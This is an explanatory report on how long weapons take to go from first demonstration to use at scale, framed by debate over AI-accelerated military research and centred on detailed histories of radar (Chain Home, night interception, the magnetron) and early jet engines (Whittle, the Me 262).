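# How long new weapons take to go from invention to use at scale

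## What counts as invention, and what counts as fielded at scale?

Militaries seldom get to use a new weapon soon after its invention, because engineers have to test it, factories have to make it in quantity, troops have to learn to use it, and commanders have to decide what it is for. A weapon's *lead time* is the time between two stated milestones, usually the first working demonstration and the day when trained units have enough of the weapon to affect a campaign. Planners care about lead times because they want to know when a newly invented weapon could affect a war.

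Forecasts about advanced AI have revived the question. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (June 2024), part of the essay series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligent systems working on military research could quickly take a country through "decades of military technological progress". According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), sceptics reply that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they are put into practice.

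### The milestones

Six milestones cover most of a weapon's history.

- *Idea*: someone describes how the weapon could work, in enough detail for others to act on.
- *Demonstration*: the first test showing that the physical principle works, with makeshift equipment if need be.
- *Prototype*: the first complete example of the weapon, which engineers build to test and not to use in war.
- *Design freeze*: the decision to stop changing a design so that factories can tool up to make it in quantity.
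- *First operational unit*: the first military unit that has the weapon, has trained on it and has official clearance to use it.
- *Fielded at scale*: trained units hold the weapon in numbers that can affect a campaign.

Ideas make poor starting points for measuring how long a weapon takes to reach use at scale, because they can go unused for a long time. The historian Peter Westwick gives two examples in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021). Inventors understood the concept of the machine gun long before anyone could manufacture the guns and their ammunition. Scientists around the world recognised in 1939 that a nuclear weapon was possible, but the United States and its allies needed several years of enormous effort to build one.

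Every change after a design freeze means new tools and discarded parts, but a military that freezes a design too early may end up with thousands of outdated weapons.

The Pentagon's term for the first operational unit is initial operational capability. According to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's procurement school, DAU, a weapon reaches this point when some of the units due to receive it have it and can use and maintain it. It reaches full operational capability when all of those units have it and can use and maintain it. Each programme sets its own detailed criteria for both stages, so two programmes can declare initial capability with very different numbers of weapons.

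Neither term means the same as fielded at scale. A service can reach full capability with a handful of weapons if that is all it planned to buy. If it planned to buy thousands, it may have enough to change a campaign years before the last unit gets its share. No single number defines scale for bombs, aircraft and radar stations alike, so a claim that a military has fielded something at scale needs to include the number fielded.

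### What happens between them

Four kinds of work fill most of the time between a demonstration and a fielded force.

In developmental testing, engineers check whether the weapon meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops try it under realistic conditions. In the sequence DAU sets out, the Pentagon buys a small first batch before operational testing and decides on full-rate production only afterwards. A failure in either kind of testing can force engineers to change the design and test again.

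Production means making many copies that all work, which takes machine tools, materials, suppliers and skilled workers as well as a good design. According to Westwick, Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's secretive design shop, the Skunk Works, said the Soviets could not have copied the SR-71 spy plane even with the blueprints, because they were unable to cut, shape and weld titanium.

Training covers the people who fire or fly the weapon, the mechanics who repair it, and the staff who handle the information it needs or produces. Instructors have to be trained first. Much of this training has to wait until there is equipment to practise on.

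Doctrine is a military's agreed way of using a weapon, including who commands it and how it works with other forces. It often lags behind the hardware. The engineers who made aircraft nearly invisible to radar in the 1970s knew they had a technical breakthrough, but Westwick finds that its strategic implications became clear only later, and that Soviet theorists saw some of them before the Americans did.

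The four overlap in practice. An air force can train pilots on the first production aircraft while test crews are still finding faults in the same model, and what the pilots learn may change both the design and the doctrine. So it would be a mistake to estimate a duration for each and add them up.

### Hülsmeyer's ship detector

Radar is an example of how much the choice of milestones can change the measured time from invention to use at scale. It has at least two plausible starting points, and the earlier one is a device that failed.

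Christian Hülsmeyer was a 22-year-old engineer in Düsseldorf who wanted to stop ships colliding in fog. His device, the Telemobiloskop, had a radio transmitter and a receiver side by side, with shielding between them so that the receiver responded only to waves reflected off something metal. The German patent office rejected his first application, in November 1903, and accepted a second, dated 30 April 1904 (Bauer 2004, *Hülsmeyer's early radar commitments*).

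On 17 May 1904 Hülsmeyer showed the device to shipping engineers and reporters in a hotel courtyard in Cologne. The target was a gate about ten yards away. According to a newspaper report translated in IEEE Milestones' *Evidence for the success of Hülsmeyer's demonstrations on 17 May 1904*, the returning waves rang a bell, lit a lamp, turned a small motor and set off some cartridges. The reporter gave the range as three to five kilometres, although the demonstration that morning did not show this, and wrote that the invention could be especially valuable to the military. According to several accounts, the party then walked to the Rhine to detect passing ships, but IEEE Milestones found no firm proof that this second trial succeeded.

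A trial in Rotterdam on 9 June provides better evidence. Hülsmeyer took the device round the harbour on a small ship, in front of delegates to a shipping conference. Their minutes, which Bauer quotes, record that it responded every time a vessel passed and that the trial proved the principle correct, though "with an unfinished apparatus". The device could not yet measure distance.

The project then stalled. Hülsmeyer's business partner announced a stronger set with a range of about two miles, but a new trial at the Hook of Holland failed, and the shipping lines recorded in their minutes of June 1905 that "probably nothing more will be heard of it". Bauer found no detailed account of the trial, but suggests that several nearby coastal wireless stations may have interfered, since the receiver had no tuning and could react to any strong radio signal. Ferdinand Braun and Guglielmo Marconi held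 the patents on the tuned circuits that might have solved the problem.

Demand was also weak. Shipping lines could already send messages between ships by wireless and saw no compelling need for a detector, according to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War*, a 2015 study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The radio company Telefunken turned the invention down in August 1905. In October, Hülsmeyer had his firm's name removed from the Cologne business register.

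Engineers can still argue over whether this was radar, since the word stands for "radio detection and ranging". *History Update*, an article in the digital library of the British engineering institution IET, concedes that purists who deny it the name are technically correct, because the device did not directly measure range, but says it contained the essential elements. In terms of the milestones above, Hülsmeyer demonstrated one principle, that a ship reflects enough radio energy to be detected, but he did not show that the same held for an aircraft.

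### Thirty-five years or four and a half

British researchers first detected an aircraft by radio in February 1935, and by September 1939 Britain had 18 radar stations connected by land line to its fighter force's headquarters. The dates in the Office of the Secretary of Defense study can be used to calculate at least four different lead times.

| Start | End | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Hülsmeyer's demonstration, May 1904 | 18 linked stations, September 1939 | 35 years |
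| British demonstration, February 1935 | 5 stations working, autumn 1938 | about 3½ years |
| British demonstration, February 1935 | 18 linked stations, September 1939 | about 4½ years |
| British demonstration, February 1935 | 30 main stations and 31 for low-flying aircraft, summer 1940 | about 5½ years |

All four are correct, but the 35 years include three decades in which hardly anyone was trying to build such a weapon. Radio technology had to improve first, and researchers did not produce the focused, pulsed beams that could give warning of aircraft until the mid-1930s. The British programme grew out of a chance finding by post office engineers, whose radio signals had bounced off a passing aircraft, and not out of Hülsmeyer's work.

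The four and a half years are the better guide for a government that has already decided it wants a weapon and needs to know how soon it can have one. The figure makes the programme look somewhat faster than it was, because it leaves out a generation of earlier work on radio by other people. Someone who has just discovered a new physical effect, with no customer and no industry behind it, is closer to Hülsmeyer's position in 1904.

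Modern procurement statistics also use different start and end points. David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, found in *Acquisition Cycle Time* (2016) that major American programmes since the late 1980s had taken a median of roughly eight years from their formal start to initial operational capability. Most programmes formally start at or just before the Pentagon approves full-scale development, so this figure leaves out much of the earlier research. A 2011 Army review, which Tate also cites, advised planners to expect 8 to 14 years for revolutionary weapons, counted from the decision to look for a new weapon to the decision to begin production, before any unit had one to use. Because the two figures cover different stretches of a programme's life, the gap between them does not measure how much longer revolutionary weapons take than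 ordinary ones.

### Three traps in measuring

Even with clear milestones, the choice of cases can skew a comparison, because famous weapons are usually the ones that worked. Between 1995 and 2009 the US Army spent only about a quarter of its development money on programmes that delivered something to troops, according to the same Army review. Cancelled programmes have no end date, so they drop out of the averages, and Tate argues that they would tend to have taken longer than the rest. The Marine Corps, for instance, had been trying since 1995 to buy a fast, long-range amphibious troop carrier, and in 2016 it did not expect to field one before 2025. Because it had gone through a succession of programmes, no single programme's schedule shows the full three-decade wait.

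Other failures have faded from memory. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, lists the US Navy's flying aircraft carriers of the 1930s, fighters meant to be carried by bombers, and nuclear-powered bombers. Selective memory may also affect plans for new weapons. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, in the Texas National Security Review, says the causes of over-optimism in American weapons buying include historical stories about technology's role in victory and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Radar, the jet engine, the atomic bomb and precision-guided munitions (bombs, missiles and shells that correct their path in flight) all succeeded, so their lead times show how long a weapon takes if it works, but not how likely it is to work.

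War also distorts comparisons, because it changes how much a government will spend to get a weapon quickly. Participants in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, said the country could never have done it in peacetime, under Congress's usual spending limits. They were proud of the work and their claim can't be tested, but the general point is hard to dispute. Anyone who compares the bomb's schedule with that of a peacetime fighter aircraft is also comparing budgets, priorities and appetites for risk. War can also cause delays. In the spring of 1940 the British ordered 4,000 radar sets for aircraft hunting submarines, but German bombing and the urgent need for night-fighter radar delayed production, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense study. Some programmes are hard to class as either wartime or peacetime. Britain built its first radar stations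 in peacetime, but its government already feared enemy bombers.

The last mistake is to count units built instead of units ready to fight. Factory output is easier to find in the records, but it can be very misleading. In 1939 the prototype radar sets of Germany and the United States were better than almost all British ones, but only Britain had an effective organisation for using them. The British army did worse with radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns. It put great effort into the sets, but no one worked out how to connect them to the guns, and crews had to improvise crude links during the first month of the Battle of Britain in 1940. Counting the sets delivered would have put the radar in service before crews could use it properly.

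An earlier official definition of full operational capability, found in a glossary of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, avoids this error. It requires that the weapon have an "adequately trained, equipped and supported military force or unit" to operate it. This report uses "fielded at scale" in the same sense, counting the units that can use the weapon rather than the number of weapons built.

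The rest of this report gives the dates of all six milestones for each weapon, as far as the records allow, and states which two milestones each lead time is measured between. For British radar, for example, it gives "four years and seven months from the demonstration of February 1935 to 18 linked stations in September 1939", with a note that the programme ran in peacetime.

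## How long did radar take?

Britain had 18 linked radar stations four and a half years after its first radar test. Engineers could detect aircraft at useful distances within months of that test. Much of the remaining time went into building the stations and learning how to turn an echo on a screen into an order that a pilot could follow.

A pulsed radar sends out a very short burst of radio waves, and a receiver picks up any echo. Radio waves travel 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo that returns after a thousandth of a second has come from something about 150 kilometres away. The British stations, known as Chain Home, had fixed aerials that "floodlit" a wide area of sky (Neale, 1985, *The Chain Home radar system*). The operator read the distance off a line on a cathode ray tube and found the bearing by comparing the strength of the echo in two aerials set at right angles. According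 to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, the operator did this by turning a dial until the blip disappeared, then switched to a second set of aerials and did the same for height.

### From Daventry to a chain of stations

In 1934 researchers at the Air Ministry, the department in charge of the Royal Air Force (RAF), concluded that they had no hope of giving enough warning of a bombing raid without new ideas. They asked for a committee of outside scientists, which first met on 28 January 1935 under the chemist Henry Tizard. Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, found that death rays would need too much power and suggested radio detection instead.

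His colleague Arnold Wilkins set out the idea in a paper dated 12 February. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense study, the paper already proposed a central control room to plot the results and a device on friendly aircraft to tell them apart from enemy aircraft. The control room was not in charge until late 1938, and the device was not generally available until 1940.

The test took place near Daventry on 26 February. Wilkins and a driver had put up two aerials in a field the night before. They had no transmitter, so they used a nearby BBC station's signal while a Heyford bomber flew along its beam. According to IET Archives, the bomber's first pass was too far east and nothing showed on the screen. On later passes the trace beat rhythmically, and the observers estimated that they could follow the aircraft for about eight miles. A. P. Rowe of the Air Ministry, who was there,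 told the committee that the test had proved "beyond doubt" that aircraft reflect detectable radio energy. In his report, part of which appears in *Radar Personalities*, he left open whether anyone could locate an aircraft accurately.

Air Vice-Marshal Hugh Dowding, who oversaw RAF research, immediately provided £12,300. (Bournemouth University's *After the Daventry Demonstration* gives £10,000.) On 13 May a team of four moved to Orford Ness, on the Suffolk coast. By late June they could detect a flying boat at 17 miles, and within two months of arriving they had reached 40 miles, although the RAF wanted 100. In *British Radar in WW2*, Watson-Watt includes a photographic record from 24 July 1935, when the team was tracking one aircraft and unexpectedly detected others.

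In December 1935 the Treasury allocated £60,000 for five radar stations to protect the Thames Estuary, less than ten months after the Daventry test and before any full-size station existed. The first, at Bawdsey in Suffolk, was working by August 1936, according to Purbeck Radar, a local history group.

The engineers saved time by settling for modest technology. They chose wavelengths that the radio equipment of 1935 could handle, although this required steel towers 110 metres high and left the radar unable to detect aircraft near the ground. The US Navy made a similar choice in late 1938, when superiors ordered engineers who were already working on a higher-frequency set to freeze the existing design and build a prototype for trials at sea. The prototype was ready in January 1939, and the first of 20 production sets arrived in May 1940, about a year and a half after the freeze.

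Although it used familiar technology, the British chain grew slowly. Robert Hanbury Brown, a physicist who joined the team as a junior, later called its first attempt to demonstrate the system to the RAF, in 1936, almost disastrous. Only five stations were working by autumn 1938, nearly three years after the Treasury provided the money. The Munich crisis that September prompted the Air Ministry to speed up construction, and Britain had 18 stations by September 1939 (some histories count 20 or 21). The radar contracts placed by then came to £10 million, more than 130 times the first two grants combined.

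The chain still could not detect aircraft below about 1,000 feet. Army researchers who were building a radar to aim coastal guns provided a solution. By May 1939 their set could measure the distance to a ship 15 kilometres away, and they later found that on a high tower it also detected low-flying aircraft. The first station to use the set this way opened in November or December 1939, and by the summer of 1940 there were 31 of these Chain Home Low stations alongside 30 main stations. They were deployed quickly partly because the set and the network for reporting what it detected already existed.

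### Two years at Biggin Hill

Dowding took charge of Fighter Command, the RAF's new home-defence force, in July 1936. He and Tizard knew that early warning would help little unless fighters could reach the right place in time. Tizard wanted to find out how long an interception would take if controllers learned a bomber's approximate position when it was ten minutes from the coast.

The trials that followed began on 5 August 1936 at the Biggin Hill airfield in Kent. Campbell reconstructs them from Air Ministry files in *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'*. Campbell's father, Sholto Douglas, organised the trials, and Campbell argues that historians have undervalued his part in radar, but the dates and results come from records made at the time.

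In the first runs, the bombers flew a straight course from a known starting point at an agreed height, and the fighters intercepted them 26 times out of 28. Then the organisers let the bombers change course at will. After each turn, the navigation officers on the ground had to work out a new course for the fighters and radio it to them. The delays built up, and some interceptions failed. The officers had considered a machine to do the calculations but at first preferred to judge the course by eye, using their experience. In September Tizard pointed out that the officers' errors would grow with every turn and every extra minute, so they would need radio bearings to locate their own fighters.

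As the crews improved, the organisers let the bombers change height and finally speed. By April 1937 controllers were getting fighters to within three miles of an evading bomber in 85 per cent of 20 experiments.

All of this happened without radar. Minutes of a meeting on 21 April 1937, which Campbell cites, record that no radar station had been available up to then, although the Office of the Secretary of Defense study describes the trials as built around one. The organisers hoped to have a station from July. The RAF therefore spent at least eight months practising with information that it did not yet have the equipment to collect. This probably saved a good deal of time, because the controllers could start learning from their mistakes before the stations were available.

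Real radar reports brought new problems. Reports from different stations could contradict each other, so someone had to decide which to believe before passing anything on, a step called filtering. In 1937 Watson-Watt set up a group at Bawdsey to work on filtering with the RAF, according to *Radar Personalities*. The teams also had to find reliable ways to send reports to operations rooms, plot bombers' tracks and assign a target to each fighter unit.

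More ordinary problems also took up time. The aircraft posing as bombers were too slow to be realistic, and foreign broadcasting stations interfered with the radios in every exercise. In December 1937 Dowding complained that he had learned of the next round of trials by chance, and proposed that the trials use his radar stations only when his own staff did not need them.

The organisers expected the experiments to take a few months, but they went on for two years. From early 1938 Fighter Command practised discreetly on Dutch and German airliners, because regularly intercepting them would have been a diplomatic embarrassment. A permanent Filter Room at its headquarters, Bentley Priory, took control on 8 November 1938.

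The first complete test of the system came in the air exercises of summer 1939. Scientists sat in the operations rooms looking for bottlenecks and found that staff often lost track of a raid when it passed from one section to the next. They recommended giving one officer the sole job of tracking raids between sections.

### How a plot reached a fighter

Dowding described the finished system in an official report on the fighting of 1940, Dowding (1946), in *The Battle of Britain*. A raid coming in over the sea led to this sequence:

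1. A radar operator measured the position of an echo, and the station reported it by telephone to the Filter Room.
2. Filter Room staff compared reports from different stations, removed the surplus and tried to work out whether the aircraft were hostile. Liaison officers from the RAF's bomber and coastal forces were on hand with details of their own flights.
3. The staff passed the track by direct telephone line to three levels at once: Fighter Command's own operations room, the regional Group and the local Sector.
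4. The Group commander decided which Sector should meet the raid, and with how many fighters.
5. The Sector commander chose the units and directed them by radio. "Vector 230", for example, meant fly on a course of 230 degrees.

The Sector also had to know where its own fighters were. Selected aircraft automatically transmitted a signal for 15 seconds of every minute, and two or three ground stations took bearings on it. The radar stations faced out to sea, so the Observer Corps tracked raiders by eye and ear once they had crossed the coast.

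Any delay along this route made the plot less useful. Campbell gives a lag of 90 seconds between a radar operator's sighting and the plot's appearance on Group and Sector tables. The Office of the Secretary of Defense study says reports went through Fighter Command to Groups and Sectors in "as little as four minutes". A bomber flying at 250 miles an hour covers about six miles in 90 seconds and nearly 17 in four minutes.

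The telephone network was a large project in itself. The General Post Office built it, adapted it as the system changed and repaired it after bombing. The Association of RAF Fighter Control Officers' *Understanding The Dowding System* says historians too often overlook this work.

The system's estimates of the number of aircraft in a raid were sometimes wrong by three or four hundred per cent. It was growing so quickly that Dowding found it hard to train technicians and maintain the equipment. In March 1940, six months into the war, he called radar "very capricious and unreliable" but better than nothing. But that summer it gave ample warning of German daylight attacks. Dowding later wrote that the system had grown step by step over about four years, which fits the dates from Biggin Hill onwards.

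### Night bombers

Sector controllers could bring a fighter close enough for its pilot to see a formation of bombers in daylight, but not close enough to find one bomber in the dark. Watson-Watt had warned the Tizard committee about this problem in February 1936, predicting that an enemy would attack at night or through cloud if radar worked by day. His team started work on a radar small enough for an aircraft to carry, and in September 1937 an early version located the aircraft carrier *Courageous* through heavy cloud.

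Progress after that was slow. In July 1939 Douglas ordered 21 radar sets for fighters, but technicians had to make them by hand, and the RAF had only four aircraft fitted with them when war broke out.

The Germans began their night offensive against London on 7 September 1940. They flew an estimated 6,135 night sorties that month, and British fighters destroyed four bombers. On the night of 14 November, when the Germans devastated Coventry, Fighter Command flew more than 120 sorties and shot down no aircraft.

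Douglas replaced Dowding later that month. His report, *Air Operations by Fighter Command* (Douglas, 1948), explains why airborne radar had "solved only half the problem". Reflections from the ground drowned out any echo from further away than the fighter's height above the ground, and even at high altitude the range was at most three and a half miles. A controller on the ground therefore had to steer the fighter to within about three miles of the bomber, at roughly the same height, but the coastal stations and the Observer Corps could not supply accurate enough positions.

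As a stopgap, engineers adapted Chain Home Low into an inland station for ground-controlled interception. Its screen showed both the bomber and the fighter, so one controller could talk the pilot into position. Crews tried out prototypes in combat that winter, and the first six stations started work in January 1941.

At first the new stations could not measure height accurately. Controllers had to work out tactics as the equipment arrived, and there was an acute shortage of controllers and of people to operate the sets in the aircraft. The sets often broke down in damp conditions. At the end of December Tizard put the disappointing results down to "lack of training, maintenance and good engineering, not to lack of science".

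In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 night sorties for every German aircraft it shot down. The figure fell to 47 with the new ground stations, better airborne sets and new techniques. Seventeen ground stations were operating by the middle of the year. The defenders shot down 435 night raiders during 1941, 357 of them from April onwards.

Radar deserves only part of the credit for this. Clear, moonlit spring nights and larger raids also made bombers easier to find. On 10 May, during the heaviest raid on London, defending fighters claimed to have destroyed 23 bombers, and 19 of those claims came from single-engined fighters whose pilots relied on their eyesight. Still, Watson-Watt estimated that radar-equipped fighters were about five times as effective at getting into combat under the control of the new stations as under other methods of control.

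It is also doubtful that radar ended the Blitz, though the Office of the Secretary of Defense study suggests it did. Douglas had good reason to credit radar, but he thought the raids ended mainly because Germany moved its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union. He wrote that German losses were rising but would not have stopped the raids on their own.

### Germany and Japan

Germany had a comparable start. In 1933, Rudolf Kühnhold of the German Navy suggested that very short radio waves might locate ships and perhaps aircraft. In February 1936 GEMA, a firm working for the navy, tested a set that missed a ship because its antenna was badly aligned but detected an aircraft 28 kilometres away. Two months later the navy decided to fit radar to all its cruisers and battleships. The *Graf Spee* went to sea in August 1939 with the first operational set on any warship. The set failed in October.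 The crew had a poorly trained operator and no manuals or circuit diagrams, and took a week to repair it.

The navy also had an excellent air-warning radar, later known as Freya, which it kept secret from the German air force until July 1938. The air force then bought some, but treated them as a way to save on ground observers and sent the radar reports through the observers' communications network, which was too slow. Each air district defended its own targets, and there was no central filter room to sort the reports.

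At the start of the war, German radar detected British bombers on their way to the port of Wilhelmshaven, but fighters were only taking off as the bombers headed home. The Germans learned from this, and when the British came back on 18 December 1939, the fighters were ready and only 10 of 24 bombers returned home. But Germany did not put its warning system, guns and fighters under a single headquarters until February 1944, eight years after GEMA's test. American radar operators at Pearl Harbor also gave a warning in 1941, but it led to no action.

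Japanese researchers had promising early results too. In 1926 the engineer Hidetsugu Yagi invented an antenna that the British and Americans later used in airborne radar. Japan's military did not realise the antenna's value for radar until it captured British equipment in Singapore in 1942. The Japanese army could detect passing aircraft by radio in 1936. By 1941 it had 120 sets along the coast of the Sea of Japan, but they were inaccurate at long range and the army stopped developing them. The navy ordered a crash programme in August 1941, but none of its ships at the Battle of Midway ten months later had radar.

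Japan's army and navy ran separate radar programmes, and manufacturers needed permission to share one service's information with the other. The two services' devices for identifying friendly aircraft used different frequencies. By one estimate, Japan had only 5 to 10 percent of the research staff that the United States thought a full radar programme required. It was also short of good vacuum tubes, which all radar then needed. Military secrecy wasted some of its engineers' talent, because civilian engineers could not visit radar sites or learn how their equipment had performed in combat. By the end of the war, Japanese radar was about as advanced as British radar had been in 1940.

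These comparisons cannot isolate one cause, because the countries were not trying equally hard to build the same thing. Britain expected to be bombed, while Germany and Japan planned to attack and had less interest in a defensive device. Still, the comparisons make it hard to argue that the date of the first successful experiment determined which country had a working system first.

### The magnetron

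In 1940 two physicists at the University of Birmingham, John Randall and Harry Boot, developed the cavity magnetron, a small device that produced powerful radio pulses at a wavelength of around 10 centimetres. Night fighters' radar then used a wavelength of 1.5 metres. With the shorter wavelength, an aerial small enough to fit in an aircraft's nose could produce a narrow beam. The crew could keep this beam clear of the ground and so find bombers flying low.

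*The Development of Centimetre AI* (Burcham, 1945), an article in the journal of Britain's radar research establishment, documents centimetre radar's path from the laboratory to the squadrons unusually well. Soon after receiving their first magnetrons in the summer of 1940, researchers picked up echoes from huts a mile and a half away, and within days they had detected an aircraft. One of them said that all that remained was to "put it in an aeroplane".

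That took until April 1941. The team had to design a transparent nose for the aircraft, a spinning mirror to sweep the beam across the sky, and a display that aircrew without scientific training could read. A reliable switch that let one aerial both transmit and receive did not appear until May or June. A manufacturer then made 12 sets for service trials in the autumn, and a batch of 100 went into use in parts of four squadrons in early 1942. Those squadrons shot down about 100 bombers in nine months. The planners set out a programme for large-scale production of an improved version only at the start of 1942.

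Tizard took a magnetron to the United States in September 1940 as part of an exchange of technical secrets. Bell Laboratories quickly put it into production, and a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced 150 different radar systems during the war. Germany had abandoned its own centimetre-wave research before the war because it lacked staff and a powerful enough source. In February 1943, a British bomber carrying a microwave navigation radar came down near Rotterdam, and German engineers had a prototype copy ready for testing within six months. By the time they had largely caught up, in late 1944, Germany did not have enough aircraft to carry advanced radars.

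### Radar's lead times

Three British projects have records good enough to date most of the milestones.

| Milestone | Early-warning chain | Night interception | Microwave radar for night fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | February 1935 | February 1936 | Early summer 1940 |
| Demonstration | February 1935 | September 1937 (against a ship) | Summer 1940 |
| Prototype | August 1936 | August 1939 | April 1941 |
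| Design freeze | No single date | No single date | 1941 |
| First operational unit | Autumn 1938 (5 stations) | January 1941 (6 ground stations, with radar-equipped fighters) | Early 1942 |
| Fielded at scale | September 1939 (18 stations) | Mid-1941 (17 ground stations) | 1942 (100 sets) |
| Demonstration to scale | About 4½ years | About 3¾ years | About 1½ years |

The totals fell at least partly because of wartime urgency and the RAF's existing experience with radar. The early-warning chain was a peacetime project until its last days, whereas the other two finished under bombardment. By 1942 the RAF already had night-fighter squadrons, ground controllers and mechanics who knew radar, so the new microwave set could replace an old one. In 1935 the RAF had none of these and had to create the organisation along with the equipment.

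## How long did the jet engine take?

Jet fighters took much longer than radar to go from a first test to use at scale. Engineers in Britain and Germany ran their first jet engines in 1937, and each country had a jet unit ready for combat in July 1944, but jets did not make up most front-line fighters until around 1950. British radar took only four and a half years, partly because its designers could make do with the radio equipment of 1935, whereas jet engines needed metals that no one yet made.

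In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, and fuel burns in this air in a combustion chamber. The hot gas shoots out of the back, which pushes the aircraft forward. On its way out, the gas spins a turbine, a wheel of blades that drives the compressor. The turbine blades are especially hard to make because they sit in very hot gas while the rotation pulls them outwards with great force. Under these conditions metal gradually stretches, an effect called creep. Until the early 1940s, engineers thought it impossible to make materials good enough for the turbine and several other parts, according to *The Development of the B-52 and Jet Propulsion* (Mandeles, 1998).

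The attraction was speed. Propellers become extremely inefficient at around 500 miles an hour, whereas turbojets start to become efficient at about 400.

### From Whittle's patent to the Meteor

Frank Whittle, a young RAF officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. The Air Ministry knew about the application but did not make it secret, so anyone could read the patent from April 1931. German trade officials in London bought copies and sent them to research institutes and manufacturers, according to the University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development*, which Whittle's son Ian wrote.

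In 1935 Hans von Ohain, a physicist at Göttingen, thought of a different kind of jet engine. Whether Whittle's work influenced him is disputed. John Mortimer argues in *Thesis on the development of the jet engine* that Ohain's professors must have been talking about Whittle's patent, but this is a guess.

Like Hülsmeyer with his ship detector, Whittle had no customer for his idea. He made little progress until two friends helped him set up a company, Power Jets, in 1936. Its first engine ran in April 1937. Ohain had the support of the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel, and ran an experimental engine on hydrogen that year, probably in September, though he remembered it as March. Ohain's team flew first, in late August 1939, when a Heinkel aircraft with one of his engines stayed up for six minutes. The Air Ministry had given Whittle little money until June 1939, and his engine first flew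 on 15 May 1941.

The United States started late and copied a British design. In October 1941 it received one of Whittle's engines and the design details of a newer one. General Electric (GE), which had long experience with turbines, was testing its own version by March 1942. The first American jet, the Bell XP-59A, flew with two GE engines on 2 October 1942, less than a year after the British engine arrived.

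Britain took much longer to get Whittle's engine ready for factory production. *Frank Whittle's W2B Turbojet* (Jones, 2013) describes the delays. Power Jets could not manufacture in quantity, and in 1940 the established aircraft-engine firms were fully occupied with piston engines, so the government gave the work to Rover, a car maker. In May 1940 Whittle found flaws in the design, and Rover did not receive the basic layout of the revised engine until early 1941. Surges in the airflow, failed bearings and split combustion chambers then held up development. Turbine blades made of Nimonic, a new heat-resistant alloy, were not available until May 1942. Whittle suggested twisting the blades by five degrees to reach the intended thrust, but Rover took almost two years to adopt the idea.

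Jones defends Rover against the many writers who have blamed it for being slow, and compares its task with that of Ford and Packard, which mass-produced Rolls-Royce's Merlin piston engine during the war. Ford and Packard started with complete drawings of an engine that already worked in combat, whereas Rover had to develop its engine and prepare to manufacture it at the same time. GE's experience supports this defence. GE was free to change Whittle's aerodynamic design, which Rover's contract forbade, but it too had trouble producing the engine on schedule. By the time GE could make it in quantity, a much more powerful design had overtaken it, and the government cancelled the remaining orders.

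Rolls-Royce took over the engine from Rover in April 1943 and named it the Welland. The design was not frozen until July 1944, the same month that the RAF's first jet fighter, the twin-engined Gloster Meteor, went into action against German V-1 flying bombs.

### The Messerschmitt 262

The German air force ordered three prototypes of the Messerschmitt 262 jet fighter in March 1940. The airframe was ready long before its engines. In *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter*, the aviation historian Alfred Price recounts that test flights began in 1941 with a piston engine in the nose. On 25 March 1942 the test pilot Fritz Wendel took off with two BMW jet engines as well, but several compressor blades snapped and both jets failed almost at once, so he had to land on the piston engine.

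Messerschmitt changed to the Jumo 004, an engine from the rival firm Junkers. On 18 July 1942 Wendel made the first flight on jet power alone, which lasted 12 minutes.

The Luftwaffe was in no hurry to get a jet fighter at this point. It was fighting in North Africa and deep inside the Soviet Union, where its piston-engined fighters were a match for enemy fighters and could fly from rough airfields. A short-range jet that needed long, smooth runways and constant maintenance was of little use there. The Luftwaffe ordered 15 pre-production aircraft and raised the order to 30 in October 1942.

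American daylight bombing changed Germany's priorities in 1943. Price dates the order for large-scale production to August. The historian Lutz Budrass traces the decision to mass-produce the engine to a meeting on 25 May (*The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*, 2018). The plan was to build 60 aircraft a month by the end of May 1944.

The engine was not ready. The Allied blockade had left Germany very short of nickel and chromium, which make steel resistant to heat. The turbine blades contained some of both, but not enough to prevent creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load, and mechanics had to change an engine once its blades had stretched past a set limit. The flame tubes, in which the fuel burned, were mild steel with a baked-on coating of aluminium, and they slowly buckled. Pre-production engines rarely ran for more than ten hours.

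Junkers improved the engine in small steps, and could not freeze the design until it knew that the changes worked. Engines still lasted less than 20 hours in the spring of 1944, when a test unit received its first aircraft. In June the nominal life reached 25 hours, which was still very short, but Germany was desperate enough to accept it and freeze the design. Production engines began to arrive in reasonable numbers in August and September. By then, more than a hundred finished fighter airframes stood without engines. Price concludes that, if anything, Germany started building the aircraft too early.

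### Did Hitler delay it?

A popular explanation for the Me 262's late arrival is that Hitler insisted on using it as a bomber. He wanted fast jets to attack Allied troops as they landed in France. On 23 May 1944 he learned that none of the Me 262s built so far could carry bombs, and he ordered the Luftwaffe to bring the aircraft into service first as a fighter-bomber.

By Price's estimate, this order delayed the first fighter unit by less than three weeks. The engine was not ready for mass production when Hitler gave the order, and he withdrew it in September, soon after production engines began to appear. By the end of that month the first fighter unit, Kommando Nowotny, had 23 aircraft with the new engines and was moving to its combat bases.

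This estimate covers only the date at which one unit was ready. The order also sent new aircraft to bomber units when fighter pilots could have been learning on them, but few aircraft were involved. The Luftwaffe received fewer Me 262s in July and August combined than the 91 it received in September, so a different decision could have given the fighter force at most 90 more aircraft over those two months. Engine problems would also have kept many of them on the ground. The test unit that became Kommando Nowotny had 15 early fighters that summer and rarely had more than four fit to fly.

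Budrass writes that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, withheld resources from the Me 262 and its engine to discredit Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft production for the Luftwaffe. This may have delayed the jet longer than the bomber order did, because it affected the factories directly, but it is hard to tell by how long.

### Five hundred aircraft, sixty in service

By the beginning of 1945 the Luftwaffe had received more than 500 Me 262s. On 10 January its records showed only about 60 with operational units: 52 fighter-bombers, five reconnaissance aircraft and four night fighters. None was in service as a day fighter, the role for which Messerschmitt had designed the plane.

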